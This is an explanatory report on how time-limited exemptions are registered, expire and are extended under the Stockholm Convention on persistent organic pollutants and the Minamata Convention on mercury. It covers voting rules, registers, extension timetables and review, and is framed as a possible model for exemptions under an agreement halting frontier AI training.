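# How exemptions expire and are extended under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, and what this offers as a model for AI training exemptions

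## The two conventions and why their bans have exemptions

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants bans or restricts a growing list of toxic, long-lasting chemicals, and the Minamata Convention on Mercury phases out products and industrial processes that use mercury. Both global treaties allow exemptions. A country can register to continue a named use for a limited time, and the exemption expires automatically unless the member countries jointly extend it. Governments have worked with rules of this kind for chemicals since 2004. An agreement to halt the training of the most capable AI systems would raise a similar problem, since its members would probably want to permit some training runs without letting the permissions become permanent.

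### What each convention does

Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) are toxic carbon-based chemicals that resist breaking down and build up in living tissue. Air, water and migrating animals carry them far from where they were released. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001, and it entered into force on 17 May 2004. The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official record of who has joined, lists 186 parties. A party is a state or a regional body, such as the European Union, that has agreed to be bound by the convention. The United States signed on 23 May 2001 but has never ratified, so it is not a party.

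The Stockholm Convention started with twelve substances, known as "the dirty dozen", including the insecticide DDT and the PCBs once common in electrical transformers. Parties have been adding to the list since 2009. *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, records that the parties added the pesticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals in May 2025.

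Listing a chemical means adding it to one of the convention's annexes, and the annex determines what parties must do about it. Parties must eliminate the production and use of Annex A chemicals and stop trade in them, except as the annex permits. They must restrict Annex B chemicals but need not eliminate them. Annex C covers pollutants that form unintentionally, for instance in waste incinerators, and the exemption rules do not apply to it.

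The Minamata Convention is named after the Japanese bay where mercury in industrial wastewater poisoned thousands of people in the mid-twentieth century. Governments adopted it on 10 October 2013, and it entered into force on 16 August 2017. It had 153 parties in November 2025 (Ripley, Laurens and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Sixth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*). According to an announcement on the convention's website, Trinidad and Tobago was due to become the 154th on 24 September 2026.

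Mercury is an element, so nobody can eliminate it. The Minamata Convention instead sets rules for mining, trading, using, emitting and disposing of it. Annex A lists products with mercury added and Annex B lists manufacturing processes that use mercury, so the letters don't mean what they mean in the Stockholm Convention. Most entries carry a phase-out date, after which a party may not allow anyone to make, import or export the product, or to use mercury in the process. In the original text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2017), the date was 2020 for most batteries, many lamps and skin-lightening creams, and 2025 for chlor-alkali production, the process that makes chlorine and caustic soda.

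A battery maker reading the Minamata Convention in 2013 had about seven years before it would need an exemption. The Stockholm Convention gives less notice, because a new listing takes effect one year after the United Nations formally notifies the parties. The expert review beforehand gives industry some warning, but much of the time to adjust has to come from the exemption itself.

### Who decides

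Each convention makes its decisions at a Conference of the Parties (COP), a meeting of all its parties now held roughly every two years. The conventions number their COPs separately, so Stockholm's COP-6 met in 2013 and Minamata's COP-6 met in November 2025. Each party has one vote. The European Union, on matters within its powers, can cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty, provided those states do not vote themselves.

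Each convention also has a secretariat, which the United Nations Environment Programme provides. Its staff prepare the meetings, circulate documents and keep the public register of each party's exemptions and their end dates, but they cannot extend an exemption.

The Stockholm Convention has an expert body as well, the POPs Review Committee (POPRC). Governments designate its members, who are specialists in assessing or managing chemicals, and the COP appoints them with regard to geographical balance. The treaty, in the edition that the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention published as *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (2020), lays down the route from proposal to ban:

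1. A party proposes a chemical, and the committee screens the proposal against criteria in the treaty.
2. The committee writes a risk profile, to establish whether the chemical is likely to travel far enough and do enough harm to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty does not stop the proposal here.
3. The committee invites information from parties and observers and evaluates the possible controls.
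4. It recommends whether to list the chemical, by consensus if it can and by a two-thirds majority if it cannot, and the COP decides.

Listing a chemical can be slow. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which industry uses in metalworking, leather and soft plastics, were under review for ten years before the committee recommended listing them, and the COP did so in 2017.

The Stockholm COP settles the exemptions in the same decision as the ban. It names the permitted uses in the annex, and a party can register only for those uses. The POPRC's earlier evaluation of controls therefore gives governments and industries a chance to argue that they cannot yet do without a chemical. The Minamata Convention does not establish a counterpart to the POPRC. Any party may propose a product or process for listing, with information on whether mercury-free alternatives are available, affordable and safe,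 and the COP then considers the proposal.

### Why the negotiators allowed exemptions

The Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions*, a page of guidance for parties, presents exemptions as a way for countries to start reducing a chemical even where substitutes do not exist yet or are hard to obtain. For example, regulators approve an aeroplane as a particular design, and an airline cannot freely swap its materials afterwards. The listing of decaBDE, a flame retardant, therefore exempts aircraft types approved before December 2022 and their spare parts.

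Exemptions probably also kept countries in the treaties, though this is an inference from how the treaties work, not a reason the secretariat gives. Neither convention allows reservations, which states often use to excuse themselves from particular clauses when they join a treaty. Without exemptions, a government whose farmers or factories still depended on a listed chemical would have had to stay out or break the rules as soon as it joined. Instead, it could register for an exemption when it joined.

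A party can reject later listings, which are amendments to the annexes, in writing within a year. Some parties, including Argentina, Australia and Bangladesh, have declared that no such amendment binds them until they ratify it. A later listing that makes no allowance for existing users may therefore bind fewer countries.

The number of exemptions governments allow varies widely from one chemical to the next, and a ban can be adopted with none. In 2022 the COP listed PFHxS, one of the fluorinated "forever chemicals", without exemptions. Three years later it agreed to list chlorpyrifos with many, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

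### Four kinds of permission

The two treaties allow otherwise banned uses in four ways, which differ mainly in who may rely on them and what ends them.

A *specific exemption* under the Stockholm Convention permits a named use of a listed chemical for a limited time. Generally, only parties that register for the exemption may use it, and it normally expires five years after the listing takes effect. UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from ultraviolet light, has a specific exemption for the mechanical separators in blood collection tubes. A party using an exemption must still prevent or minimise human exposure and releases into the environment.

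An *acceptable purpose* exists only for chemicals in the Stockholm Convention's Annex B, and it has no automatic expiry date. The best-known case is spraying DDT against disease-carrying insects. One chemical can have an open-ended permission for one use and a time-limited one for another. In the 2019 version of the annex, for example, using the fluorinated chemical PFOS to make bait for leaf-cutting ants on farms was an acceptable purpose, while its use in hard-metal plating and certain fire-fighting foams had only time-limited specific exemptions.

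A *Minamata exemption* postpones a phase-out date for one party. The party writes to the secretariat to explain why it needs more time. It must do so when it joins the convention or, if an amendment adds a product or process, before that amendment takes effect for the party. The exemption can cover a whole category or part of one. For example, a country whose chlorine plants could not give up mercury by 2025 could register for up to five more years, and the limit is ten years in total. The exemption would cover only plants that existed before the country became a party, because the treaty bans mercury in newer ones and allows no exemption from that ban.

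An *exclusion* takes a use out of the ban entirely. The opening lines of the Minamata Convention's Annex A exclude products essential for civil protection and military uses, products for research and for calibrating instruments, products used in traditional or religious practices, and vaccines with the mercury-based preservative thiomersal. They also exclude certain switches, display lamps and measuring devices where no feasible mercury-free replacement is available. Parties don't have to register for an exclusion or explain why they need it, and it has no end date. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to Annex A of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2024) shows that when the parties tightened the annex in 2022 by adding eight entries with a 2025 phase-out date, they left the exclusions unchanged.

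The Stockholm Convention has a narrower exclusion for research, limited to laboratory-scale quantities and reference standards. It has no general military exclusion, so defence users of Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant that the COP listed in 2023, need a specific exemption. Whether a military use faces an expiry date therefore depends on which treaty covers the substance and what the negotiators originally wrote into that treaty.

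### Consensus, votes and the unfinished rule

The voting rules determine how hard it is to create, extend or remove any of these permissions, and in both conventions the general rule is still incomplete. In rule 45 of each convention's rules of procedure, the text that would provide for a vote on matters of substance is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on.

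The Minamata Convention Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties* (2025) reproduces the Minamata version. The agreed first sentence requires parties to make every effort to reach consensus. The second sentence, in brackets, would let a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting decide as a last resort. The Minamata COP adopted the rest of the paragraph at its first meeting in 2017 but failed to settle this sentence at each of the next four. Ripley and colleagues report that delegates at COP-6 deferred it again, to COP-7. A paragraph on who decides whether a matter is substantive or procedural is also in brackets, which matters because a simple majority decides procedural questions.

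The Stockholm Convention has been in the same position for longer. According to its *Rules of Procedure*, the first COP adopted the rules in 2005 without the second sentence of rule 45(1). As a result, the rules do not provide for voting on matters of substance, according to *BRS Treaties • Stockholm Convention*, a factsheet from SPREP, the Pacific islands' regional environment organisation.

In practice, parties make substantive decisions by consensus, which means that nobody present formally objects. A few determined governments can therefore delay a decision for years. The Stockholm parties began discussing a compliance mechanism, a procedure for dealing with parties that break the rules, at COP-1 in 2005 and agreed on one only at COP-11 in 2023.

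Amendments to the annexes are an exception, because the treaties provide for a vote on them. Under both conventions the parties must first exhaust all efforts at consensus, and after that a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. Abstentions do not count, so if 100 parties voted yes or no, 75 yes votes would be enough. This majority is still hard to reach. In 2023 a proposed amendment to the Rotterdam Convention, a sister treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, needed the same majority and narrowly failed in a vote.

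A three-fourths majority could therefore list a chemical over other parties' objections, and could add a new type of exemption to an annex or remove one. Extending one party's registered exemption is harder. Both treaties let the COP "decide" on an extension without specifying a majority, and since the decision is almost certainly one of substance, it falls under the unfinished rule. A single objection can then block the extension, and the exemption ends on its expiry date. An acceptable purpose has no expiry date, so a government that wants to end one must persuade every other party or get a three-fourths majority to amend the annex.

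## How registration works and when an exemption expires

Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention and Article 6 of the Minamata Convention determine when an exemption ends. Both cover registration, expiry, extension, withdrawal and the closing of the register. They differ mainly in when a country's five-year period begins. Under the Stockholm Convention, it begins when the ban on a chemical takes effect for that country. Under the Minamata Convention, it begins on a phase-out date set in the annex, which is the same for every country however late it joins.

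### Who may register, and when

Under Article 4, paragraph 3 of the Stockholm Convention, a state may register for specific exemptions "on becoming a Party" by writing to the secretariat. It chooses from the types of exemption in the annexes. Each type is either a named use of a chemical or the production of the chemical for permitted uses. The convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* reproduces Article 4 in full.

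The paragraph does not mention chemicals that the COP lists after a country has joined, although later listings have produced most of the exemptions. In practice, existing parties register exemptions for these chemicals too. In February 2026, for example, South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment (2026) gave companies 30 days to make submissions on newly listed chemicals, including medium-chain chlorinated paraffins. The department would then review them and register any exemptions the country needed.

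The Minamata Convention is stricter about later additions. A party must register for an exemption by the day the amendment takes effect for it, which can be long before the ban begins. In November 2025 the parties agreed to phase out dental amalgam, a mercury-based filling material, by 2034, except where a dentist considers it necessary for the patient. According to the convention's *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B*, the amendment takes effect on 23 March 2027 for parties that neither reject it nor have to opt in. A government that expects to need a wider exemption after 2034 must therefore register by March 2027, more than seven years before the ban begins.

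The treaty text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office lets a party that has already cut most of the listed products to negligible levels follow its own strategy instead of the phase-out dates. A party that does so cannot claim exemptions for the product categories concerned.

Under both conventions, a government can first register for an exemption without anyone's approval. The Minamata Convention requires a statement explaining the need, while Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention requires only a written notification. Some governments register as a precaution. The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for PFOA, a fluorinated chemical used in firefighting foams and many industrial products, lists Argentina as exempt for foam. Argentina explained that it appears not to import or use these foams, but wants the exemption until it can be sure. It also registered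 for medical devices, although its health ministry did not know whether any contained the chemical.

Some Minamata registrations are just as broad. Ghana and India registered to make, import and export every product then listed in Annex A, and Botswana and Madagascar registered to import all of them. But Argentina registered only to make clinical thermometers.

Making the first registration this easy is defensible. A government may not know which of its companies use a chemical until after the parties have agreed to ban it, and the end date limits the harm from an unnecessary registration. But easy registration also makes the number of registrations a poor measure of how many countries depend on a banned use.

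### What the registers show

Both public registers list the parties with exemptions, what each exemption covers and when it ends. The Stockholm register leaves out permissions that every party may use without registering, so it doesn't list everyone who may lawfully use a chemical.

The online Stockholm register also has columns for quantities and reasons, but the entries are often uninformative. In the PFOA register, Japan estimates about 44 tonnes a year for each of its two entries, while nearly every other entry lists the quantity as unknown or not provided. South Korea justifies all its entries, from semiconductors to car interiors, with the same statement that it needs more time to find alternatives and treat waste as it phases out PFOA in firefighting foam. Another government could not learn from these entries whether a semiconductor plant still needed PFOA.

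The Minamata register is smaller. Fourteen parties had exemptions, according to the convention secretariat's note *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025). Thirteen had registered for products and six for manufacturing processes, including five that had registered for both. The United States had registered only for a process, chlor-alkali production.

The Stockholm register also matters for trade. Under the treaty text from the Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, a party may export a listed chemical for use only to a party that is allowed to use it, or to a non-party that certifies each year that it will meet certain safeguards. Once no party has an exemption in effect for an Annex A chemical, parties may export it only for environmentally sound disposal.

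### When the five years begin

Under Article 4, paragraph 4 of the Stockholm Convention, registrations expire five years after the convention enters into force "with respect to a particular chemical". This could mean the date a listing takes effect generally or the date it takes effect for the party concerned. The secretariat uses the party's own date. For example, Japan's PFOA entry for medical devices ends on 26 February 2030, and a footnote explains that this date depends on when the amendment took effect for Japan.

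A party may also choose an earlier date, so exemptions for the same use can end years apart. For PFOA in semiconductor manufacturing, the European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom chose 4 July 2025. Switzerland's exemption ended on 3 December 2025, five years after the listing took effect for most parties. South Korea's date was 2 June 2026, and Argentina's is 6 April 2028.

South Korea and Argentina have later dates because a new listing binds them only after they formally accept it. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names twenty countries with this arrangement, including China, India and Russia. A listing can take effect in a country years after the COP adopts it. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022) covers listings adopted between 2011 and 2019, all of which took effect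 for Canada on 1 August 2022.

This way of counting gives countries some reason to delay accepting a listing. The listing does not bind a country until the country accepts it, and the country can still get a five-year exemption at that point if the exemption remains open.

Under paragraph 5 of Article 6 of the Minamata Convention, an exemption expires five years after the phase-out date in the annex unless the party chose a shorter period. The drafters chose a fixed date to remove any incentive to delay joining, according to the *Ratification and Implementation Manual* (2019), a guide for governments on the website of the Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of campaign organisations. The manual gives the example of mercury thermometers, which have a 2020 phase-out date. An exemption for them could last until 2025 whether a country joined in 2017 or 2022, so the country that joined in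 2022 would get only about three years.

The fixed date removes the reward for joining late, but not every reason to wait. A country outside the convention doesn't have to stop making mercury thermometers, so losing two years of a future exemption may matter little to its government.

Expiry also has different effects under the two conventions. Under the Stockholm Convention, a party must treat a stockpile as waste once no exemption or acceptable purpose allows its use, unless the party may still lawfully export it. Minamata's product bans do not cover use, so a clinic can keep using a mercury thermometer it already has, and a shop can sell mercury batteries already in stock. But a chlorine plant that uses mercury must convert or close when its exemption ends.

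### Extensions, the ten-year ceiling and withdrawal

The Stockholm COP may extend a registered exemption by up to five years at the party's request. Article 4 does not limit the number of extensions, so a party could in principle request another extension every five years for as long as the other parties agreed. South Korea is the only party to have made such a request, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*.

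Minamata's rule is much tighter. The COP may extend an exemption only "once per product per phase-out date", for five years or for a shorter period if the party requests one. Paragraph 9 bars any party from having an exemption in effect more than ten years after the phase-out date. Article 6 gives the COP no power to make an exception.

The one-extension limit matters most to a party that asks for too short an extension. Suppose a party has an exemption until 2025 and extends it to 2027. If its replacement lamps are late, it cannot ask for another three years, even though the first extension could have run to 2030. A cautious government would therefore ask for the full five years, so the limit weakens the incentive to set an early end date.

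The limit refers only to products, so a literal reader could argue that the COP may extend a process exemption twice, for two years and then for three. But the ten-year ceiling covers both products and processes, so a second extension could give a party flexibility but no extra time overall.

Under both conventions, a party can withdraw its exemption at any time, without the other parties' consent, by writing to the secretariat and naming an end date. By July 2025 no party had withdrawn a Minamata exemption. That is not surprising, since a party gains little by giving up an exemption it no longer uses, and keeping it protects against a mistake.

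### When registration closes to everyone

Under paragraph 9 of Stockholm's Article 4, once no party is registered for a particular type of exemption, nobody can register for it again, and this takes no decision by the COP. If three countries have registered to use a chemical in textiles and the last of them withdraws its registration or reaches its expiry date, the exemption ends for all parties, including those that join later. The COP would have to amend the annex to bring it back.

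The rule first had a large effect on 17 May 2009, five years after the convention entered into force. By then no party was registered for the specific exemptions for six of the original chemicals, including aldrin, chlordane and mirex, or for DDT's specific exemptions. The secretariat shaded these exemptions grey in the printed treaty to show they were closed. DDT's acceptable purpose for disease control stayed open because the rule applies only to specific exemptions.

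An exemption that nobody uses may not expire immediately. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists no party for aldrin's two exempted uses, but gives their expiry date as 17 May 2009. The secretariat seems to have left both exemptions available for the full first five years.

When an exemption closes to new registrations, the COP normally records this in its decisions. According to a text on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties, countries can no longer register to produce and use the flame retardant HBCD or the pesticides pentachlorophenol and endosulfan. According to another, under InforMEA's *Exemptions*, the same is true of lindane as a treatment for head lice and scabies.

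One registration is enough to keep a type of exemption open, which is a weakness in the rule. Argentina's semiconductor entry for PFOA runs until April 2028. If the United States ratified the convention in 2027 and accepted the PFOA listing, it could apparently register for the same use and keep the exemption open until 2032. Another latecomer could then register before the American exemption ended. A series of overlapping registrations could keep the exemption open without the COP ever granting an extension. Few countries are left to join, but this could realistically happen because twenty countries accept new listings separately.

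The Minamata Convention closes registration five years after the phase-out date for a product or process, unless at least one party still has an extended exemption for it. In that case, new registrations are still allowed, and those exemptions end ten years after the phase-out date.

The parties may have departed from this rule in 2025. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) extended exemptions held by Bangladesh, India and Thailand. Paragraph 5 of the decision notes, citing paragraph 8 of Article 6, that no state may register for an exemption from the 2020 phase-out dates after 31 December 2025. Yet paragraph 8 allows new registrations where another party has an extension. The *Ratification and Implementation Manual* had already described such a case, in which a country joining in 2027 could register for a thermometer exemption until 2030 if the COP had extended another party's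 exemption.

The texts could be reconciled by applying the phrase "with the exception of the extensions" in paragraph 5 to the bar on new registrations as well as to the expiry of old ones, though the sentence does not read naturally that way. A country joining in 2027 would have a good argument from the treaty itself, since a COP decision is not a treaty amendment. This matters little in practice, because the original parties missed their chance to register when they joined and few countries have yet to join.

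### Three sets of dates

The table applies these rules to mercury products, two mercury processes and PFOA in firefighting foam. Minamata's annexes give phase-out dates only as years. The Minamata rows use the end of each year because Decision MC-6/7 treats exemptions from a 2020 phase-out date as lasting through 31 December 2025.

| Banned use | Start of the five years | First exemption ends | Latest possible end |
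|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury products with a 2020 phase-out date | End of 2020 | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
| Acetaldehyde production using mercury | End of 2018 | End of 2023 | End of 2023, as no party obtained an extension |
| Chlor-alkali production using mercury | End of 2025 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
| PFOA in firefighting foam, most parties | 3 December 2020 | 3 December 2025 | No fixed limit |
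| PFOA in firefighting foam, South Korea | June 2021 | 2 June 2026 | No fixed limit |

Under the Minamata Convention, a party with an exemption for mercury thermometers had to stop making and trading them after 2025 unless the COP extended the exemption. With an extension, it could continue until the end of 2030. It could not then ask for a second extension, which the ten-year limit would also prevent.

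Ghana and India registered exemptions for producing acetaldehyde with a mercury catalyst. These could have been extended until 2028 at the latest, but no party asked for an extension before they ended in 2023, so registration closed permanently. The Minamata Convention's register lists Argentina, Ghana, Iran, Peru and the United States as having exemptions for chlor-alkali production. Those exemptions last until 2030, and each country may ask for up to five more years.

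The COP adopted the PFOA listing in 2019, and the United Nations notified the parties on 3 December. The listing took effect for most of them a year later, so their five-year exemptions for foam ended on 3 December 2025. South Korea had to accept the listing before it took effect there, and did so on 5 March 2021, according to the *Declaration made upon ratification* in the World Intellectual Property Organization's treaty database.

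The United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2026), a formal notice to the parties, quotes the rule that an amendment takes effect for such countries on the ninetieth day after acceptance. Ninety days after 5 March 2021 is 3 June 2021, and five years after that is 3 June 2026, one day later than the date in the register.

The missing day probably comes from a difference in counting. When South Korea accepted a further set of listings on 29 April 2026, the United Nations gave their effective date as 28 July. Enviliance, a service that follows environmental regulation, reports that the Korean government's notice gave 27 July. The same one-day difference would explain the 2 June date. The COP has since extended the foam exemptions to 2 June 2030.

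### Whether a new phase-out date restarts the clock

Under the Stockholm Convention, an amendment can start a new five-year exemption period for a chemical that has been listed for years. South Korea had a second foam exemption, for PFOS, which the COP listed in 2009. South Korea accepted that listing in May 2012, so a five-year period starting when the listing took effect would have ended in 2017. In the register, however, the PFOS foam exemption has the same 2026 expiry date as the PFOA one. The secretariat must therefore have counted from the 2019 amendment to the permitted uses of PFOS, which South Korea accepted on the same day as the PFOA listing.

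Minamata's text would also allow a restart, because the five-year period and the ten-year ceiling both run from the phase-out date in the annex. The drafters seem to have expected some products to have more than one date, since they limited extensions to one "per product per phase-out date". If the COP changed a product's date from 2020 to 2028, an exemption could apparently last until 2033, or 2038 with an extension.

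The COP has not done this for any of the original products. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) sets out the current product list, in which the original entries still have their 2020 dates. When the parties tightened the rules in 2022 and 2023, they added new entries with later dates. For instance, the 2020 entry for batteries excluded button cells with very little mercury, and a separate entry now bans those after 2025. An exemption for these button cells would run for its own five years, but it would not give a party more time for the other batteries.

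In the 2022 decision *MC-4/3*, the parties to the Minamata Convention noted that each product entry is a separate amendment for the purpose of taking effect. The convention's *Information on the entry into force of amended annexes A and B* (2025) likewise describes the 2023 changes as adding nine new products, even though several are further varieties of products already on the list.

Cosmetics are a harder case because their two entries overlap. The 2020 entry bans cosmetics with more than one part per million of mercury, and the 2025 entry removes that threshold. A high-mercury skin-lightening cream falls under both. A party exempt from the 2025 entry until 2030 might argue that it could keep making the cream, but the 2020 entry would still forbid it. Accepting the argument would mean that an amendment meant to tighten the ban had loosened it, which would be surprising, though neither the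 treaty text nor these decisions expressly rule it out.

No party appears to have tried this. In August 2025, every registered product exemption was due to end that year, whereas a full exemption from one of the new entries would run until at least 2030. For parties that the amendments bind automatically, the deadlines to register had passed on 28 September 2023 for the 2022 additions and 25 April 2025 for the 2023 additions. Many of the most likely applicants did not need an exemption. Of the fourteen parties with exemptions, China had rejected the 2023 additions, and seven others, including India and the United States, would be bound only if they opted in, which they had not done by May 2025.

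For the original products, then, only changing the phase-out date in an existing entry would clearly start a new exemption period. This would probably help parties that already had exemptions more than those that had never registered, because Article 6 reopens registration only for products that an amendment adds. Such a change would be an amendment, so a three-fourths vote could postpone a phase-out date for everyone, even though a single objection can probably block an extension for one country.

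## How a party asks for an extension and how the request is reviewed

A party that needs more time must ask the COP for an extension before its exemption expires. The Stockholm parties worked out their procedure between 2005 and 2015, and it allows almost a year to review a request. The Minamata parties adopted a much shorter one in November 2025, at the same meeting where they decided their first requests.

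### The two timetables

Both procedures set deadlines by counting back from the last COP before the exemption expires. The table compares the Stockholm Convention's review process with the timeline in the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025).

| Time before the COP | Stockholm Convention | Minamata Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The party sends its request and justification to the secretariat | – |
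| 11 months | The secretariat circulates them to parties and observers and asks for relevant information | – |
| 6 months | Parties and observers send their information | Preferred deadline for the party's request |
| 5 months | The secretariat sends all parties the complete file, translated where necessary | – |
| 3 months | The secretariat circulates its own report | – |
| 2 months | – | Final deadline for the party's request |
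| At the meeting | The COP decides | The COP considers the request |

Under the Stockholm Convention, a party must request an extension at least twelve months before the last COP that precedes its exemption's expiry. Because the COP meets only about every two years, the deadline can fall anywhere from about one year before expiry, if the exemption expires just after a COP, to almost three years before, if it expires just before the next one. In the latter case, the party must apply when it has used little more than two years of a five-year exemption. South Korea's PFOA exemption for firefighting foam ran from June 2021 to June 2026. The last COP before it expired opened on 28 April 2025, so South Korea had to apply by 28 April 2024.

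A government applying that early has to guess how far its industries will have progressed two years later, and the timetable has no step for correcting the guess. South Korea nevertheless revised its requests in December 2024, after the deadline for other parties to send information had passed, according to the Stockholm Convention's record of the case.

Minamata's two-month minimum probably comes from the time it takes to prepare documents. Before COP-6, when there was no agreed timeline, the secretariat told parties to send requests by 8 September 2025, eight weeks before the meeting opened. The rules of procedure require supporting documents to be available six weeks ahead, and the secretariat needed two more weeks to process them. A party that applies at the last moment under the new timeline will leave the others about six weeks to study its case.

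The late deadline lets a party apply with recent evidence. If the Minamata COP continues to meet every two years, its last meeting before the chlor-alkali exemptions end in 2030 will be in late 2029. A government could wait until about September 2029 to apply, and by then it should know whether its chlorine plants will convert in time. A party can also apply to an earlier COP. The treaty limits the number of extensions but not the number of requests, so a party that applied early and was refused could presumably try again.

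The parties set these deadlines in COP decisions, not in either treaty, so a COP could probably agree to consider a late request. But the lateness would give any opponent an easy reason to object.

### What the party has to show

Under the Stockholm Convention, a party that wants an extension must submit a report justifying its "continuing need" for the exemption. The convention's guidance does not set a format for the report, so the party largely decides how much evidence to provide.

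According to the Stockholm Convention's *Decisions*, the parties endorsed a form for extension requests in 2005 and adopted criteria for reviewing exemptions in 2006. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 May 2006* (2006) says Tanzania wanted the criteria to cover parties that had requested financial help, as well as those that had requested technical help, to phase out the production in question. The European Union and Canada had concerns but eventually agreed. Tanzania presumably thought that a government that had sought money for a phase-out and not received it should not be treated like one that had made no effort. The current guidance mentions neither the form nor the criteria, so it is unclear how much they would count today.

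The treaty itself contains one instruction on how to judge a request: the COP must take "due account" of the special circumstances of developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mainly formerly communist countries). The COP doesn't have to favour these countries, and a richer country can also get an extension.

The Minamata Convention is more specific. Under paragraph 6 of Article 6, the COP must take due account of:

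- a report from the party that justifies the extension and outlines what it has done, and plans to do, to end its need for the exemption as soon as feasible;
- available information, including on alternatives that use no mercury or less mercury than the exempted use;
- activities planned or under way to store mercury and dispose of mercury waste in an environmentally sound way.

Under Decision MC-6/6, the party should provide this information for each product or process in its request. A government that wants more time for both lamps and thermometers has to explain each one, and cannot rely on a general statement that its industries are not ready. The reference to alternatives that use less mercury also lets other parties ask why a factory that cannot yet stop using mercury has not at least used less.

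On paper, Minamata applicants have more to prove, because they must present a plan for ending the exempted use, while Stockholm applicants need only show that the use is still necessary. But the Stockholm procedure tests applicants' claims better. Other parties and observers, who can include industry groups and campaigners, have about five months to send information. The secretariat then reviews the technical and economic evidence, the availability of alternatives and the options for controlling emissions. Minamata's timeline has no round of comments and does not require the secretariat to write an assessment. The secretariat may consult the requesting party, but most of the information on alternatives will come from that party, which has an interest in showing that there are none.

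Neither convention sets a threshold that a request must meet to succeed. Taking "due account" of something requires the COP to consider it but not to reach a particular conclusion, and both treaties provide only that the COP "may" extend an exemption. It could refuse a request backed by a thorough plan or grant one with little justification. This flexibility has some value because a small country replacing hospital thermometers and a large one converting chlorine plants face very different problems. But it also means that a government cannot tell beforehand what evidence would be enough, and that a party opposing a request cannot point to a test the applicant has failed.

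The Stockholm COP may compromise by granting a party less time than it requests, and may also make recommendations to the party. Under Minamata's text, an extension lasts five years unless the party asks for a shorter one, so the COP apparently cannot shorten it on its own initiative. Sceptical governments would have to persuade the party to ask for less time, and their main leverage would be the threat of blocking the request.

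### Why no expert body judges the request

The Stockholm parties considered having experts assess extension requests. When they adopted the review process at COP-1 in 2005, they left out two paragraphs they had not agreed on. COP-2 adopted the criteria in 2006 but postponed the unresolved issues again.

By COP-3, held in Dakar in 2007, the main issue was who should assess a request. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 April* (2007) records that delegates discussed whether to create a separate body to make recommendations on extensions for Annex A chemicals or leave the whole task to the COP. The European Union wanted extensions only in well-justified cases and proposed that the secretariat review the requests. Japan and Canada doubted that the secretariat should recommend whether a government got its extension, and suggested the POPRC instead.

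Canada then proposed a compromise in which the secretariat would prepare a report without a recommendation, and the arrangement would end at COP-4 unless the parties renewed it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *POPS COP-3 Highlights* (2007), delegates changed the text to ask the secretariat to "prepare a report" and agreed to review this task at COP-4.

The compromise spared international civil servants the awkward task of judging governments, but it left nobody to judge the requests before the COP met. Delegates receive a summary of the evidence and must decide what it justifies. The POPRC can still review whether anyone needs a whole category of exemption, and such reviews have ended some categories, but it doesn't have to examine individual parties' requests.

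There is a reasonable case for leaving the POPRC out. Its expertise is in chemicals, so it might have little to add if a request depends on how many foam systems a country has and how quickly its contractors can replace them. But the committee could say whether the alternatives work and whether similar countries have already switched. Without such a finding, a government that doubts a request has to make the technical case against it alone.

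The review process also had an expiry date. At COP-4 in 2009, the parties moved that date to 2015, according to the decision on InforMEA. They had little immediate use for the process because, as they noted in the same decision, all the registered exemptions for the original chemicals had been cancelled. At COP-7 in 2015, they made the process open-ended but kept the right to review and amend it, according to the later decision, also on InforMEA. No party used the process until nine years later.

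### What happens if the parties do not agree

If the COP does not agree to an extension, the exemption expires on the date in the register, even if the applicant met every deadline. Opponents do not need to pass a decision to end it. By contrast, permission for an acceptable purpose, such as spraying DDT against malaria, continues by default.

A single objection can in principle block an extension, and the three-fourths vote available for amendments probably could not be used to override it. The European Commission's *Possible extension of the specific exemption for PFOA in fire-fighting foams* (2024) argues that an extension would not amend the Stockholm Convention, because PFOA's entry in Annex A does not specify how long the exemption lasts. The Commission had asked the secretariat to confirm this.

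Delay can be as damaging to the applicant as refusal. Under the Stockholm Convention's rules of procedure, an item that a COP does not finish normally moves to the agenda of the next ordinary meeting, but the exemption's expiry date stays the same. If an exemption had one year left and the parties postponed the decision for two years, the exemption would expire before they took it up again. The same would happen if too few parties attended, because the COP can take decisions only when two thirds of the parties (124 of 186) are present.

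An applicant in this position could ask for an extraordinary meeting. At least 62 parties, a third of the current total, would have to support the request within 90 days, and the meeting would have to take place within another 90 days. A government would struggle to get that much support for a minor exemption, though it might if many countries needed the same one. The COP would also have to waive its usual twelve-month notice period, and one objector could still block the extension at the meeting.

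The Stockholm rules may offer one way around a lone objector. If parties dispute whether a matter is procedural, and so open to a simple-majority vote, the president of the COP decides, and that ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. A president could therefore rule that an extension is procedural and put it to a vote. This would be a bold ruling, since an extension changes what a country may lawfully do, and governments that have refused to accept majority voting since 2005 would probably fight it.

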